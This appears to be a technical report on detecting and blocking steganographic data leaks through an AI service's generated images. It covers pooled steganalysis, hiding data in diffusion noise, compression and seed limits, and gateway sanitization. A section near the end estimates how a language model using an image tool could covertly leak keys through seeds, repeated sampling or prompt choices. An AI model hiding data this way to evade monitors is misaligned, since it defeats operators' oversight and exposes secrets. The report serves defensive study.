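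Some senders may be able to exceed the square-root limit even without knowing the exact distribution. In Ker's proof, the message always shifts the count of ones, and the sender does not correct the shift. A sender who can alter the whole file could change other pixels to restore the count, although a monitor could then test other statistics. *Covert Communication in the Presence of an Uninformed Jammer* (2016) cites a result that a sender with write access to the cover can hide an amount proportional to its size. *Reliable Deniable Communication* (2013) also points to models with proportional growth, and attributes their conflict with the square-root law to disagreement over which hiding methods are realistic. A server-level sender has this write access, so the square-root total is not a guaranteed maximum.

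To detect hidden data, the monitor must also know the average score of clean images to within the shift that the data causes. At a tenth of a bit per image, that shift is only one ten-thousandth of what 1,000 bits would cause. A new version of the generator, or a fashion for a certain style of picture, could easily move the average by more. If the monitor's uncertainty is a hundredth of the 1,000-bit shift, the sender can hide about 10 bits in every image indefinitely, because more images don't reduce that uncertainty. At 100 million images a day, sending the terabyte would take about 22 years. An accurate baseline therefore matters as much as a sensitive detector. An operator could build this baseline by generating clean images with the same model and settings on a separate machine that the intruder doesn't control.

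### Finding the sender

A monitor can also look for the account that is sending hidden data without identifying which files contain it. Pevný and Ker (2014) developed such a detector in *Universal Batch Steganalysis* and tested it on 800,000 images from 4,000 users of a social network. It computes the features of every image, measures the distance between every two users' collections, and ranks users by how isolated they are from their nearest neighbours. It needs no examples of altered images because it compares each user with the innocent majority.

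In each test, Pevný and Ker took 100 images from each of 100, 400 or 1,600 users and simulated one guilty user among them. They repeated every test 500 times with different users. The detector identified the guilty user correctly once the payload exceeded about 0.15 bits per non-zero JPEG value. A later version used a larger set of features, which Pevný and Ker condensed with the help of known hiding methods. They tested it with 100 users and a payload of 0.1 bits per non-zero value, spread over the images according to their capacity. A perfect detector would always rank the guilty user 1, while guessing would give an average rank of 50.5. The average rank was between 1.1 and 1.8 when the detector had been prepared for the hiding method the guilty user used, and between 1.1 and 25.9 when it had been prepared for a different method.

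These payloads are large compared with a tenth of a bit per image, and the experiment gave the detector only 100 images per user. The experiment is evidence that pooling works on varied, real-world pictures, but not that a monitor on a busy service could find a sender who spreads data thinly over many images.

The best way to distribute the payload across images depended on the detector. Packing it into as few images as possible was safer for the sender than spreading it out when the detector used the simplest measure of distance between users. Other distance measures were more sensitive to a few heavily altered images, so they detected this tactic better. A monitor therefore needs to look for outlying files as well as small shifts in the average.

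An intruder can also divide the payload among accounts. If the monitor pools evidence only within each account, using k accounts multiplies the safe total by √k. Spreading 100 million images over 10,000 accounts would raise the 1.25 megabytes to 125 megabytes, although the chance of the monitor catching at least one account would also rise. Pooling across the whole service removes this advantage but mixes the intruder's files with everybody else's.

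### False alarms

A detector with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% that checked 100 million images a day would raise about 100,000 false alarms daily. If an intruder altered 10,000 images a day and the detector caught 90% of them, only about 8% of the alarms would be real. Reviewing each alarm for one minute would take more than 220 people working eight-hour shifts, and they couldn't pick out the altered images by eye because the changes are invisible.

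Pooling results across an account's images makes the same detector far more useful. An innocent account that sends 10,000 images triggers about 10 false alarms. If the detector flags only 0.3% of altered images, an account that sends 10,000 of them triggers about 30 alarms. An innocent account would reach 30 by chance roughly once in four million cases, if its false alarms were independent. With 10,000 accounts of this size a day, a monitor that flagged accounts at 30 alarms would wrongly flag one about every 400 days.

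In practice, false alarms cluster. A user who makes only flat logos may set off the detector repeatedly for reasons unrelated to hidden data. Pevný and Ker found that differences between cameras and users were the main cause of false accusations. They tested detectors on photographs from nine people. When the training and test images came from the same person, the detectors flagged 2.0% of clean images and missed 2.2% of altered ones. When the images came from different people, those figures rose to 16.5% and 5.9%. On a service with 100 million images a day, the two false-alarm rates would mean 2 million and 16.5 million false alarms a day.

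Allowing the detector to return "don't know" reduced the errors. In the version tuned for matching sources, false alarms fell to 0.4%, but about 24% of the classifications were "don't know". On images from other people, false alarms fell to 4.1%, and about 54% were "don't know". Even the lower false-alarm rate is four times the 0.1% in the example.

These rates come from photographs and from detectors built by 2014, so they are weak evidence of how current detectors perform on AI-generated images. Detection may be easier with a single generator than with many photographers, because there are no differences between cameras and the operator can make as many clean training images as it needs. Prompts and styles still vary between users, so a detector can wrongly accuse someone whose images are only unusual. The operator can measure the false-alarm rate on its own clean output. Confirming a rate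 of 0.1% to within about a tenth of its value takes around 100,000 clean images, and the operator would have to repeat the test whenever the generator changed.

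## Bits carried by the random choices of an image generator

The square-root law does not limit a sender who can match the distribution of normal images. An AI image generator offers a way to do this because its pictures vary with the random numbers it uses. A sender who controls those numbers can hide data in them before generating the picture, so the finished file needs no alteration.

### Encrypted data in place of random numbers

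Many image generators are diffusion models, which start from a grid of random noise and remove it in steps until a picture appears. The prompt sets the subject and the noise determines much of the rest, so one prompt can produce a huge number of different pictures. In the versions most useful to a sender, the starting noise is the only source of randomness, so the same prompt and noise always give the same picture.

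Encrypted data looks random to anyone without the key. *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* (2024) proposes using random-looking codewords as the generator's randomness. Because these codewords look like the generator's usual inputs, its images keep their usual distribution. A monitor has no clean original for comparison. Detectors are also harder to train, because they learn from stable differences between clean and altered files, and this kind of generation weakens those differences (*Training-Free Color-Aware Adversarial Diffusion Sanitization for Diffusion Stegomalware Defense at Security Gateways*, 2025).

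The receiver needs the same model and a shared key. They run the generator backward to estimate the starting noise, then use the key to decode the message from that estimate. The estimate contains errors, so the sender needs an error-correcting code, but a monitor could detect the pattern in an ordinary code's redundant bits. A pseudorandom code corrects errors while its codewords still look random to any efficient observer without the key. This apparent randomness depends on an unproven assumption, which *Attribute-based Undetectable Watermarking for Generative AI Models* (2026) identifies as the hardness of "learning parity with noise", the problem of working out a hidden rule from examples when some of the answers are wrong.

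*An Undetectable Watermark for Generative Image Models* (Gunn, Zhao and Song, 2024) applies such a code to Stable Diffusion 2.1, an openly available generator. The method can encode 512 bits per image robustly, and up to 2,500 when nobody tries to remove the mark.

### The randomness ceiling

A sender who hides data only in the generator's random numbers can't send more bits than those numbers contain, or more than the receiver can recover:

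c ≤ I(R; Y) ≤ H(R)

Here c is the hidden capacity of one image, R is the set of random numbers used to generate it, and Y is the file that reaches the receiver. H(R) is the randomness in R, in bits, and I(R; Y) is the part of that randomness that Y reveals. If a generator used one coin flip per image, each image could carry at most one hidden bit, whatever its size.

Image generators usually expand a short number, called a seed, into all the noise they need. Mächtle, Shetty and colleagues (2025) found in *Prompt Pirates Need a Map* that PyTorch, the software library behind many generators, uses only 32 bits of the seed when it makes noise on a computer's main processor. The reference program for Stable Diffusion 3.5 picks from only 100,000 seeds, which is 16.6 bits. A sender who can choose only the seed is limited to these amounts.

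A sender who replaces the noise itself can hide much more data. Stable Diffusion 2.1 is a latent diffusion model, meaning that it removes noise from a small, compressed grid (the latent) and a decoder then expands the grid into a full picture. For a 512 by 512 image, the grid starts as 16,384 noise values, which take up 524,288 bits when stored as 32-bit numbers. The receiver can't recover the values that precisely, because converting the picture back into a grid loses information.

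Xu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Approximate Gaussian Mapping for Generative Image Steganography*, tried storing more bits in each noise value of such a model. The receiver read 97.8% of the bits correctly with one bit per value, 89.8% with two and 69.7% with four. The error-rate formula converts these accuracies to about 13,900, 17,200 and 7,600 net bits per image. Going from one bit to two therefore doubled the raw payload but raised the net payload by only about a quarter, and going from two to four cut the net payload by more than half. The formula probably understates the results for two and four bits, because it uses the average accuracy and some bits of each value are likely to be more reliable than others.

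### Capacity after compression

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Provably Secure Image Steganography via Latent Iterative Optimization*, measured how well data hidden this way survives common file formats. They hid one bit in each of the 16,384 noise values used to generate a 512 by 512 image with Stable Diffusion 2.1. Their receiver refines its estimate of the latent until the decoded picture closely matches the received one. They compared this method with an earlier one by Hu and colleagues. Li and colleagues report only accuracy, so the net bits in the table come from applying the error-rate formula to their figures.

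| File format | Earlier method, accuracy | New method before refinement | New method after refinement | Earlier method, net bits | New method after refinement, net bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIFF, 32-bit | 98.3% | 93.5% | 98.8% | 14,300 | 14,800 |
| PNG | 98.1% | 92.9% | 98.5% | 14,100 | 14,600 |
| JPEG, quality 90 | 96.3% | 91.2% | 96.8% | 12,700 | 13,100 |
| JPEG, quality 70 | 92.4% | 87.8% | 92.7% | 10,000 | 10,200 |
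| JPEG, quality 50 | 88.9% | 84.2% | 88.2% | 8,100 | 7,800 |

At JPEG quality 50, the earlier method can still carry about 8,100 net bits per image, or about 31,000 bits per million pixels. This is more than half of its capacity in a lossless PNG file. The watermarking system of Wu and colleagues reaches a similar rate at the same JPEG quality, but it has to lower the picture's PSNR to 37 decibels, while hiding data in the noise doesn't degrade the picture.

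Better decoding can raise the figure of 8,100. When Li and colleagues added their refinement step to the earlier method, accuracy at quality 50 rose to 92.9%, which gives about 10,300 net bits. Only the receiver runs this step, so a receiver who keeps an unreadable image may be able to read it later with a better method.

Li and colleagues measured the accuracy of raw bits, not the recovery of complete, error-corrected messages, so their figure also doesn't show that a message of that size would arrive intact. *Provably Secure Covert Messaging Using Image-based Diffusion Processes* (Bauer, Bao and Bindschaedler, 2025) measured complete messages, using Stable Diffusion 1.4 and the same number of noise values. It reports an expected 2,087 bits per image at its best setting. That is the full length of one message, so all ten messages tried at that setting must have arrived intact. In a separate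 test of 100 PNG files, 91.5% did, which lowers the expected payload to about 1,900 bits. Further tests covered resizing, cropping and JPEG compression.

| Change to the image | Bits read correctly | Complete messages recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Saved as PNG | 99.2% | 91.5% |
| Shrunk to 256 by 256 | 99.2% | 50% |
| JPEG, quality 75 | 98.9% | 40% |
| JPEG, quality 50 | 96.6% | 16.6% |
| Cropped to 509 by 509 | 98.1% | 3.4% |

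Cropping three pixels from the width and height destroyed nearly every message, although 98.1% of the bits were still correct. JPEG compression at quality 50 caused more bit errors but left more messages intact, presumably because the errors were concentrated in some of the images.

Bauer and colleagues argue that bit accuracy is not a meaningful measure, because an encrypted message with any wrong bits is useless. This holds for a stolen key if its errors go uncorrected, but a stronger error-correcting code could recover many of the failed messages. At JPEG quality 50, counting only complete messages, each image carried about 350 bits on average, while the error-rate formula gives a maximum of about 1,640. A defender should plan for the larger figure and treat the smaller one as what a working system has achieved.

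Recovering the data also takes a lot of computing. Running the generator backward took Bauer and colleagues about 20 seconds per image on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor. At 8,100 bits per image, one terabyte needs about a billion images and more than 600 years of processor time. A thief with a thousand such processors could finish in under eight months, so the computing required would not stop a well-funded thief.

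### Why some papers report 12 or 24 bits per pixel

The 8,100 net bits amount to 0.031 bpp, while other papers on generated images report rates of 9, 12 or 24 bpp. Part of this gap is real, because some generators work directly on pixels and draw a noise value for every colour value, so they use far more randomness than a latent model. Xu and colleagues hid four bits per colour value in one of these generators and read 97.0% of them correctly, which is about 9.7 net bpp by the error-rate formula. This accuracy held only for unaltered images. Distortions such as JPEG compression and added noise pushed it toward the 50% expected from random guessing, so the high rate is relevant only to services that deliver their files unaltered.

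The rest of the gap comes from how the papers count. Bauer and colleagues report about 0.5 bpp for their 2,087 bits because they divide by the 64 by 64 positions in the latent. Dividing by the pixels in the picture gives 0.008 bpp. Xu and colleagues criticize StegaDDPM, a 2023 method for pixel-based generators, because its reported rate counts the 32-bit numbers inside the generator, while the finished file has only 8 bits per colour value.

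StegaDDPM also appears in a comparison in *DTAMS* (Xue, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), where it carries 9 bpp in a 256 by 256 image. Its accuracy was 94% to 97% on clean files but fell to about 59% after JPEG compression at quality 70. If the 9 bpp were all real message bits, 59% accuracy would still leave about 14,000 net bits per image, but the criticism by Xu and colleagues makes that estimate unreliable.

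Xue and colleagues claim 12 bpp for their own method, with more than 99% accuracy on clean files and about 98% after JPEG compression at quality 70. At 12 bpp, a 256 by 256 image would hold 98 kilobytes of hidden data. But a JPEG of those dimensions at quality 70 usually takes up less than 30 kilobytes, and the latent's 4,096 values hold only 16 kilobytes as 32-bit numbers. The 12 bpp therefore can't all be arbitrary data that the receiver learns from the image alone. Xue and colleagues also call the recovered payloads "secret images" and measure their visual fidelity, which suggests that they count approximate recovery as success.

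In *No Prompt, No Leaks* (Cai, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), the payload is a picture hidden in another picture of the same dimensions. The paper gives the capacity of every method it compares as 24 bits per pixel, which is the size of the uncompressed secret picture. That picture takes up 6.3 million bits but has to pass through a latent of 16,384 values, which can hold only a twelfth as many bits when stored as 32-bit numbers.

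The network can still recover most of the secret picture because pictures are predictable. Cai and colleagues trained their system on 5,000 photographs of faces and tested it on 1,000 others, so the network could learn what faces generally look like. Even without compression, the recovered pictures had a PSNR of 46.5 decibels, meaning the typical colour value was off by about 1.2 steps. After JPEG compression at quality 50, it was off by about 3.1 steps. A viewer would hardly notice such errors in a face, but they would make an encryption key useless. They would also ruin encrypted model weights, which have no visual patterns for the network to fill in.

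A rate of 24 bpp therefore can't be used to estimate how fast a thief could leak keys or weights. The result matters more if the stolen data is a picture, such as a user's private photograph or a scanned identity document, because an approximate copy may be good enough.

### What "provably secure" covers

Bauer and colleagues prove that no monitor with realistic computing power can detect this kind of hiding from the images noticeably better than by guessing. This applies even if the monitor knows the model, the prompt, the settings and the hiding method, and can run the generator backward. The monitor lacks only the secret key and the starting noise. The proof assumes that the encryption is secure and that the generator's noise values are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative.

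Tests with ordinary detectors are much weaker evidence. Bauer and colleagues rebuilt an earlier scheme by Kim and colleagues that filled the starting noise with only a few distinct values. The resulting images looked normal, and none of the image detectors could identify them. But when the researchers ran the generator backward to recover the noise, a simple classifier used that noise to separate altered from clean images perfectly. The same classifier did no better than guessing on Bauer and colleagues' own scheme.

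Xue et al. and Cai et al. base their security claims only on tests with detectors that examine finished images, so their schemes might fail the same test. The latent settings of Xu et al. also look vulnerable. At one bit per value, three of their image detectors were wrong 46% to 48% of the time, which is close to guessing. But the Kullback–Leibler divergence from normal noise was 0.039 for each noise value. Over 16,384 values, a monitor who recovers the noise should easily detect the difference.

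Proof that a hidden message is undetectable does not guarantee that the message survives. A small crop would destroy nearly every message in the images of Bauer and colleagues, while leaving the images statistically normal. Bauer and colleagues also exclude monitors who control the platform that carries the images and monitors who look for suspicious behaviour instead of suspicious files, although an AI service's operator can do both.

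The proof assumes that the monitor doesn't know the random numbers, but the operator may know them. An operator who records them in a place the intruder can't reach can check an output by recomputing it.

Even without such records, small seeds could expose the sender. A service that expands 32-bit seeds can produce only about 4.3 billion noise patterns, and noise made from encrypted data would almost never match one of them. The proof doesn't cover this difference because it compares the hidden message with ideal random noise. Mächtle and colleagues built a tool that recovered about 95% of the seeds behind images shared on the public website CivitAI, taking 140 minutes per seed. They built it to study the theft of prompts and did not test it as a detector of hidden data. It would be too slow to check every image, and it would find no seed for about 5% of innocent images. But if it checked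 100 images from one account, it would find no seed for about five of them if the user were innocent, and for all 100 if the user had replaced the noise in every image.

### Whether a model could use this channel

The high rates require control of the sampling code, which draws the starting noise. A model-only sender lacks that control, because a diffusion model does not choose its starting noise. Gunn and colleagues, Li and colleagues and Bauer and colleagues all let the sender set the noise, so their results are not evidence that a model could do the same alone. *PSyDUCK* (Mahfuz, Torr and colleagues, 2025) is not such evidence either, because its sender and receiver share keys that steer the final steps of generation.

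A language model that uses an image generator as a tool has slightly more control, because it writes the prompt and some tools also let it choose the seed. The results of Mächtle and colleagues imply that a receiver who knows the generator and its settings could often read the seed from the finished image. This gives the model at most 32 bits per image, or 16.6 with the smaller range of seeds. A 256-bit key would need eight images at the higher rate and 16 at the lower. One terabyte would need 250 billion images even at the higher rate. A random key needs no encryption to blend in, because it already looks like a series of random seeds. An operator can close this channel by having the server choose the seed and ignore any value the model supplies.

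A model that can't choose the seed could still generate many images and deliver only the one that matches its message. Choosing among N images carries at most log₂ N bits, so ten bits take about 1,000 attempts and 32 bits take more than four billion. Xu and colleagues report that older methods, which pick a suitable picture from a collection, also carry few bits and need a great many pictures. An operator would also notice an account that generates 1,000 images for each one it delivers.

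The model can also hide data through the prompt by choosing what the picture shows, as with the red or blue bus. None of these experiments measures how many bits a model could send this way, or tests a model that tries to leak data through its images on its own. The seed limit holds for a model that chooses only the seed, but the total for a model that also writes the prompts is unknown.

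## Cleaning images at the network boundary

A defender who can't tell which images carry hidden data can sanitize all of them, changing every outgoing file slightly to destroy any data hidden in it. Sanitization raises no false alarms. It also needs no detector, which is an advantage because detectors perform poorly on hiding methods they weren't trained on. *Stego Battlefield* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight detectors on images from many hiding methods, using a score from 0 to 1 that rewards both catching altered images and avoiding false alarms. One detector scored 0.98 on the method it was trained on and between 0.01 and 0.06 on three others.

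The cleaning has to run on a machine that the intruder doesn't control, such as a gateway between the service and the internet. The easiest step is to discard everything in the file except the picture. A server-level sender can put data in comment fields or after the end of the image, and the gateway removes it by decoding each file to pixels and writing a new file from them. It is harder to damage a message hidden in the pixels while keeping the picture good enough for users.

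### Adversarial diffusion sanitization

*Training-Free Color-Aware Adversarial Diffusion Sanitization* (Frants and Agaian, 2025) measures how well several kinds of cleaning work against Pulsar (Jois, Beck and Kaptchuk, 2023), a scheme that hides data in the fresh noise some diffusion models add during generation. The sender and receiver share keys that produce streams of random-looking noise. The sender chooses among the streams according to the message, and the receiver recovers the message by working out which ones were used. An image carries about 320 to 613 bytes on average and has the same distribution as ordinary output, so a detector cannot tell the two apart.

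Frants and Agaian generated 64 images of 256 by 256 pixels with Pulsar and a public model that paints churches. Each image carried a payload of 8,192 bytes, which is exactly one bit per pixel. They cleaned the images in different ways and then ran Pulsar's decoder on the results. Their own method has three steps:

1. The gateway mixes the image with a tiny amount of random noise, as a diffusion model does at the very start of its training sequence.
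2. A pretrained denoiser estimates the clean image from the noisy one. The gateway calculates how each colour value would have to change to push this estimate further from the original, and moves the values slightly in that direction.
3. The denoiser runs once more and turns the adjusted version back into a normal picture.

If x is the noisy image and L is the average squared difference between the denoiser's estimate and the original, the adjustment in its simplest form is

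x′ = x + 0.01 · sign(∇L).

The gradient ∇L gives the direction in which L grows fastest, and "sign" keeps only whether each value should go up or down. Colour values here run from −1 to 1, so a change of 0.01 is about 1.3 steps on the usual 0 to 255 scale. A second version moves the red, green and blue values of each pixel as a unit, which reduces coloured speckle.

The adjustment targets a step common to many diffusion schemes, in which the receiver uses the model to trace a picture back to the noise behind it. This step works only if the model responds to the received picture almost exactly as it would to the original. Because the receiver's decoder is unknown, the gateway designs the adjustment to disrupt a denoiser that behaves similarly.

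The table lists the results from least to most damaging to the message. The paper reports error rates but no capacities, so the net bits come from applying the error-rate formula to 65,536 raw bits per image.

| Treatment | Decoder failure | Bit error rate | Net bits per image | PSNR, decibels | LPIPS | Time, milliseconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6% | 0.288 | 8,800 | – | 0 | 0.3 |
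| Noise and denoising, no adjustment | 7.8% | 0.470 | 173 | 50.5 | 0.0008 | 28 |
| Mild blur | 12.5% | 0.471 | 156 | 38.4 | 0.0329 | 2 |
| Resize to 224 by 224 and back | 59.4% | 0.482 | 63 | 36.3 | 0.0647 | 2 |
| JPEG, quality 90 | 89.1% | 0.485 | 41 | 43.4 | 0.0028 | 2 |
| Adjustment, colours together | 98.4% | 0.486 | 39 | 46.3 | 0.0022 | 83 |
| Strong blur | 100% | 0.490 | 18 | 30.4 | 0.2606 | 2 |
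| JPEG, quality 70 | 100% | 0.493 | 10 | 37.5 | 0.0126 | 2 |
| Adjustment, colours separate | 100% | 0.495 | 6 | 43.8 | 0.0048 | 83 |

Frants and Agaian conclude that their method disrupts the decoder more than JPEG compression does for a similar loss of quality. The failure rates support this, at 98.4% against 89.1% for JPEG at quality 90, but the difference comes from only six of the 64 images, and the two treatments leave almost the same number of net bits. Picture quality is a better argument for the method. When it moves the colours together, it leaves about as much hidden data as JPEG at quality 90 but changes the typical colour value by 1.2 steps instead of 1.7. When it moves them separately, it matches JPEG's PSNR and leaves about a seventh of the hidden data, although its LPIPS is worse.

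This method takes more computing time than JPEG recompression. A service that sends 100 million images a day would need about 96 graphics processors like the RTX 5080 used in the test to clean them all, while JPEG recompression would need about two such machines. These figures are for small images, and larger images would take longer.

The test also favours the defender, because the gateway denoised the images with the same model that had generated them. An AI service knows its own generator, but an intruder on the server could use a different one, and the paper doesn't test that case.

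### When a decode counts as a failure

In this experiment, a decode counted as a success if the decoder got at most 48% of the bits wrong. Frants and Agaian chose this lenient rule because a long payload almost never arrives perfectly, so a strict rule would have made every treatment look equally effective. They add that the rule matched the successes reported by Pulsar's own error correction. At a 48% error rate, however, the formula implies that at most 76 of the 65,536 bits get through. A decode counted as a success can therefore deliver almost no data, and a few dozen bits can still get through when a decode counts as a failure.

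Adding a little noise and removing it again had the largest effect in the table. It raised the error rate from 0.288 to 0.470, which cuts the net capacity by a factor of about 50. Only 7.8% of decodes failed under the rule, because most of the images had error rates just below the limit for failure. Frants and Agaian infer from the low failure rate that the process does little harm to the information Pulsar relies on.

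Images can still carry hidden data at the other end of the table, where the failure rate is 100%. A sender could fill an image with 65,536 copies of a single bit, and the receiver could take a majority vote. After JPEG compression at quality 70, about 33,230 copies arrive correctly on average, or 465 more than half. Chance typically moves that count by about 128 either way, so the vote gives the wrong bit about once in 7,000 images. After the strongest adjustment, it gives the wrong bit about once in 350 images. At one bit per image, a 256-bit key needs 256 images and a few repeats. An ideal error-correcting code could send the key in 27 images after JPEG at quality 70, or in seven after JPEG at quality 90.

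These estimates rest on several assumptions, some of which could be badly wrong. The formula assumes that errors are independent, so more hidden data could get through if errors are clustered. In the extreme case, part of the message arrives perfectly and the rest is pure noise. An average error rate of 0.485 would then mean that 3% of the bits arrived intact, and a receiver who knew which ones could recover about 1,900 bits per image instead of 41. For JPEG at quality 70, the receiver could recover about 900 bits instead of 10. An operator can narrow this range by recording the error rate for each image and each part of an image, as well as the overall average.

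Other assumptions make the estimates too high. The estimates assume that the payload is random bits and that the decoder doesn't favour zeros or ones. If the payload had more zeros than ones and the decoder favoured zeros, the error rate would fall below 0.5 even when no information got through, so an apparent capacity of 10 bits could be an artefact. Useful codes at these error rates also have to spread each message over many images. The test used unrounded colour values, except where the treatment rounds them. Ordinary image files store whole numbers, and this rounding could damage the message further.

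The experiment's payload was 13 to 26 times larger than the one Jois and colleagues report for Pulsar, which may also explain the high starting error. Mahfuz and colleagues put Pulsar's error rate at 23% before error correction, so 28.8% on untouched images is plausible for a channel filled to one bit per pixel. The 8,800 net bits are a theoretical maximum for that channel, about two to three and a half times what the complete scheme delivers.

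A measure that counts delivered bits would avoid most of these difficulties. *SteganoGAN* (2019) introduced one called Reed–Solomon bits per pixel, named after a common family of error-correcting codes. It divides the number of bits an image can transmit reliably by its number of pixels. *Provably Secure Robust Image Steganography via Cross-Modal Error Correction* (2024) counts the message bits a receiver can extract before the errors exceed what the code can correct.

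Without such a measure, an error rate can mislead in either direction. Sun and colleagues report that one scheme for hiding text delivered 48.6% of its messages perfectly and had a bit error rate of 0.514. These figures add up to exactly 1, so the benchmark seems to count every bit of a failed message as wrong. At that error rate, the formula would give the channel almost no capacity, although nearly half of its messages arrived intact.

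### Messages built to survive

The main objection to the experiment is that Pulsar is so fragile that any cleaning method would seem effective against it. Adding noise and removing it again changed the typical colour value by less than one step, and this alone raised Pulsar's error rate by more than 60%.

Schemes designed to survive changes to the image lose far less data to recompression than Pulsar does. Hu and colleagues' method, which hides data in the starting noise of a latent diffusion model, retains about 10,000 of its 14,100 net bits when the image is converted from lossless PNG to JPEG at quality 70. At the same setting, Pulsar falls from 8,800 bits to about 10. Hu and colleagues' images have four times the area, but the difference is still a factor of several hundred after adjusting for that. Chunky Seal, which adds its message to the finished picture, also keeps about 900 of its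 1,024 bits on large photographs at quality 50. An operator who tested recompression only on Pulsar would overestimate how well it works against an intruder using either of the other two methods.

Frants and Agaian tested only Pulsar, so their results don't show how much their adjustment would remove from a robust scheme. It would probably remove less, because it changes each colour value by about one step, while robust schemes are built to withstand JPEG's larger changes. It might still work against receivers who run a diffusion model backward, because it targets how the model processes the picture. That advantage doesn't apply against a watermark reader, which doesn't use a diffusion model.

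Decoders are also improving. *ASIR* treats recovering a message from diffusion noise as an optimization problem and searches for the message that best fits the received image. Li and colleagues' refinement step takes a similar approach. Residual capacity measured with one decoder is therefore only the amount that decoder can recover, and a better one might recover more.

A sender can adapt to known processing as well. Sun and colleagues uploaded ten images to each of X, Instagram and Facebook, then downloaded them again. They made the images with DeepMIH, which hides one picture inside another and had given the best recovery in their earlier tests. The hidden pictures came through X and Instagram in good condition because neither site compressed the uploads further in this test. Facebook compressed them more heavily, which prevented recovery every time. A sender can compare uploaded and downloaded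 images to work out how a platform processes them, then train the hiding network with a simulation of that processing. Sun and colleagues report that this makes the hidden pictures partly recoverable again. An AI service therefore can't rely on the websites where its users post images to remove hidden data, and an intruder could study a gateway with fixed settings in the same way.

One recommendation is to vary the compression randomly, so that the sender doesn't know what to train for. This helps against a sender who has tuned a scheme to one setting. It is less useful against watermarking networks, which are already trained on a random mixture of compression, crops and rotations. PixelSeal, for example, keeps most of its capacity after each of these. To defeat it, a gateway would have to vary its processing beyond the range used in PixelSeal's training, and such changes are more likely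 to bother users.

### Adding heavy noise and repainting

A stronger treatment adds noise to the image to obscure the hidden message, then uses a diffusion model to rebuild the picture. *Sanitizing Hidden Information with Diffusion Models* (Robinette, Moyer and Johnson, 2023) tested this on pictures with other pictures hidden inside them. Its system, DM-SUDS, adds noise at the level used halfway through the model's training sequence, then predicts that noise and subtracts it. The model needs no examples of hidden data.

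The test measured the correlation between the secret picture and what the receiver recovered, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. A secret counted as eliminated at 0.30 or below, and the visible picture as preserved at 0.95 or above. On pictures of 32 by 32 pixels, cleaning lowered the secret's correlation to 0.01, 0.04 and 0.25 for three hiding methods. Random noise lowered it only to 0.50 for the most robust of these methods.

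Adding noise contributes more to the cleaning than the denoiser does. When Robinette and colleagues ran only the denoiser, the hidden picture remained visible at some settings. With too little noise, a boat in one hidden picture was still recognizable after cleaning, and with too much, the visible picture became blurred. Fewer than half of the 40 noise levels they tried met their standards for both removing the hidden picture and preserving the visible one.

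The closest thing to a robust mark tested was PRIS, a scheme designed to resist JPEG compression. On 500 pictures of 128 by 128 pixels, cleaning reduced the correlation to exactly 0.30, which only just counted as elimination. A small message could still get through. If the sender and receiver had agreed on 256 possible secret pictures, a correlation of 0.30 with the right one would probably identify it and deliver eight bits. Under the paper's even looser rule for audio, a message counts as destroyed at any error rate above 0.2, where the formula leaves up to 28% of the raw bits usable.

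Picture quality dropped much more than with Frants and Agaian's method. The cleaned pictures had a PSNR of 28 to 29 decibels, so the typical colour value was off by nine or ten steps. Cleaning took 1.6 to 2.2 seconds per picture. Newer diffusion models would probably be faster and preserve quality better, but some loss of detail is unavoidable, because noise that erases a faint message also erases faint detail in the picture.

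The effect of the noise can be calculated without testing any particular hiding method. Let s be the typical size of the sender's changes to a colour value and σ the typical size of the added noise. Shannon's formula for a noisy channel limits the message in n colour values to

C ≤ (n/2) log₂(1 + s²/σ²) bits.

The denoiser can't restore information the noise has destroyed, so the limit still holds after repainting. A 256-by-256-pixel image has 196,608 colour values. If the sender changes them by 3.5 steps, as Wu and colleagues' system does, noise of 10 steps leaves at most 16,400 bits and noise of 50 steps leaves at most about 690. For changes of one step, as in SNW, noise of 50 steps leaves at most 57 bits. The limit requires noise the intruder can't predict, so the gateway has to generate its own.

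This calculation shows why heavy noise is effective against faint marks. Frants and Agaian also cite *Invisible Image Watermarks Are Provably Removable Using Generative AI* (2024) as evidence that generative models can remove invisible watermarks under suitable conditions. But the limit is low only when the sender's changes are small. A sender who hides data in a generator's starting noise can change the whole picture, including its shapes, textures and composition, so s becomes the contrast of the picture itself. If that contrast is about 50 steps, noise of 50 steps gives a limit of about 98,000 bits, which is too high to offer real protection. The repainted image must still look like the picture the service meant to send, so the cleaning has to keep the shapes and textures that may carry the message. Neither Robinette and colleagues nor Frants and Agaian measured how many bits remain in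 those features after repainting, and neither tested large watermarking systems such as PixelSeal or Chunky Seal.

Heavy cleaning can also remove the service's own watermark. A service that must mark its images would have to clean them first and add the watermark afterward, on a machine the intruder doesn't control.

### A ceiling from re-encoding

The measured effect of cleaning always depends on the sender's method and the receiver's decoder. An operator can instead limit the number of different pictures that can leave the network.

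A neural image tokenizer converts an image into a short list of symbols. Each symbol is the number of an entry in a fixed table, called a codebook, and a decoder network turns the list back into a picture. The gateway would convert every outgoing image into symbols, discard the original, and send the picture that the decoder produces. With m symbols and a codebook of K entries, there are only K^m possible lists, so the image can carry at most

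m log₂ K bits.

With 1,024 symbols and 1,024 possible entries for each, the cleaned image can carry at most 1,024 × 10, or 10,240 bits. This limit holds regardless of how the sender hid the data, how much the sender knows about the gateway or how good the receiver's decoder is. Two messages that produce the same list of symbols also produce the same picture, so no receiver can tell them apart. A code of this size is realistic, since Petrov and colleagues used a compressor with the same total of 10,240 bits for images of 256 by 256 pixels.

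The number of symbols matters far more than the size of the codebook, as these examples show.

| Symbols per image | Codebook entries | Most hidden data, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 1,024 | 40,960 |
| 1,024 | 16,384 | 14,336 |
| 1,024 | 1,024 | 10,240 |
| 256 | 16,384 | 3,584 |
| 256 | 1,024 | 2,560 |
| 32 | 4,096 | 384 |

Using a quarter as many symbols cuts the ceiling on hidden data to a quarter, while making the codebook 16 times as large adds only four bits per symbol. An operator who wants a low ceiling without ruining the picture should therefore use few symbols and a large codebook, as far as the tokenizer allows.

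The guarantee covers only the picture, so the gateway must write the file itself, with fixed settings and no comment fields copied from the server. The gateway's decoder must accept nothing from the server except the symbols. If the sender can choose among image sizes or file formats, that choice carries a few more bits, and so does the timing of each file.

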